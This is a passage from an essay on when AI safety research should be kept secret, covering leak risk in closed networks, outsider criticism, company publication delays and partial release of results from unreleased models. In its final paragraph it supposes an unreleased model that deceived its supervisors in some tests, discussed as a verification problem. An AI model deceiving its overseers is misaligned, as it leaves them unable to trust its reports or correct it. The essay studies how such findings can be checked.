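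Any network also has to be small enough to limit leaks but large enough to be useful. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking an important secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year is about 10% with ten members and 39% with fifty. A leak need not be malicious, since any member who sincerely believes the secrecy is a mistake can end it alone, as in the unilateralist's curse. But a network of ten loses much of the criticism and shared labour that make sharing within a network better than telling no one.

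Outsiders can also notice dangers that insiders miss. In the early 1970s, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory told people elsewhere that the group might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. The biologist Robert Pollack then reminded Berg that the virus causes tumours in small animals and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Crawford and colleagues write that the group hadn't fully thought through the dangers before that conversation. A harm-avoidance rule that counts only the risks of sharing would have required the student to say nothing.

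Secrecy also gives power to whoever decides what to share. At MIRI, Soares decided how much of his thinking his own team could hear. In a network, the people who control the membership list would decide which researchers can keep up with the field. One of Soares's readers thought successful alignment research might also make AI much more capable, so a closed group could get ahead of every company and have to decide what to do with its lead. Members would have promised not to exploit it, but outsiders would have no way to check. Stephen Casper thinks only people who don't stand to profit should do risky work of this kind, which would help with greed, though those people could still make bad judgements.

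### What AI companies hold back

Companies that sell AI stand to profit from keeping research secret. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was delaying "strategic" papers about generative AI (systems that produce things like text and images) by six months to avoid helping competitors.

That reason fits neither way of judging, because it concerns the company's own position and not the risk to everyone else. The delay could still do some good by keeping new ideas from rival engineers for half a year, which might slow the field slightly. But it also keeps those ideas from outside safety researchers, while the company's own engineers can use them straight away. A company with this motive will hold back whatever would help its competitors most. It has no commercial reason to hold back a paper that is dangerous but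 useless to competitors, such as one describing a new way to attack systems that nobody sells any more.

A fixed delay also ends even if nobody has learned anything. If both the benefit and the harm of F shrink by 5% of their original size each month, and nobody studies F's dangers in the meantime, waiting six months reduces F's net value from 0.005 points to 0.0035. The 2025 protein-design researchers, by contrast, waited while companies repaired their screening software, so their delay had a purpose that outsiders could check.

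Companies can also publish a result while withholding the model that produced it. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. This is close to the best case for partial release, because mathematicians can check a proof without the model that wrote it. Readers get nearly all the benefit of the result without anyone gaining access to a powerful new system.

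The same arrangement works less well for safety research. If a company reports that its unreleased model deceived its supervisors in 3% of tests, outsiders can't repeat the tests or run harder ones. They have to trust a company that would prefer the figure to be low. The company could let a few independent researchers run their own tests on the model under supervision. This would restore much of the outside criticism without releasing the model, but the researchers would have to be free to publish what they found, including results that embarrass the company.
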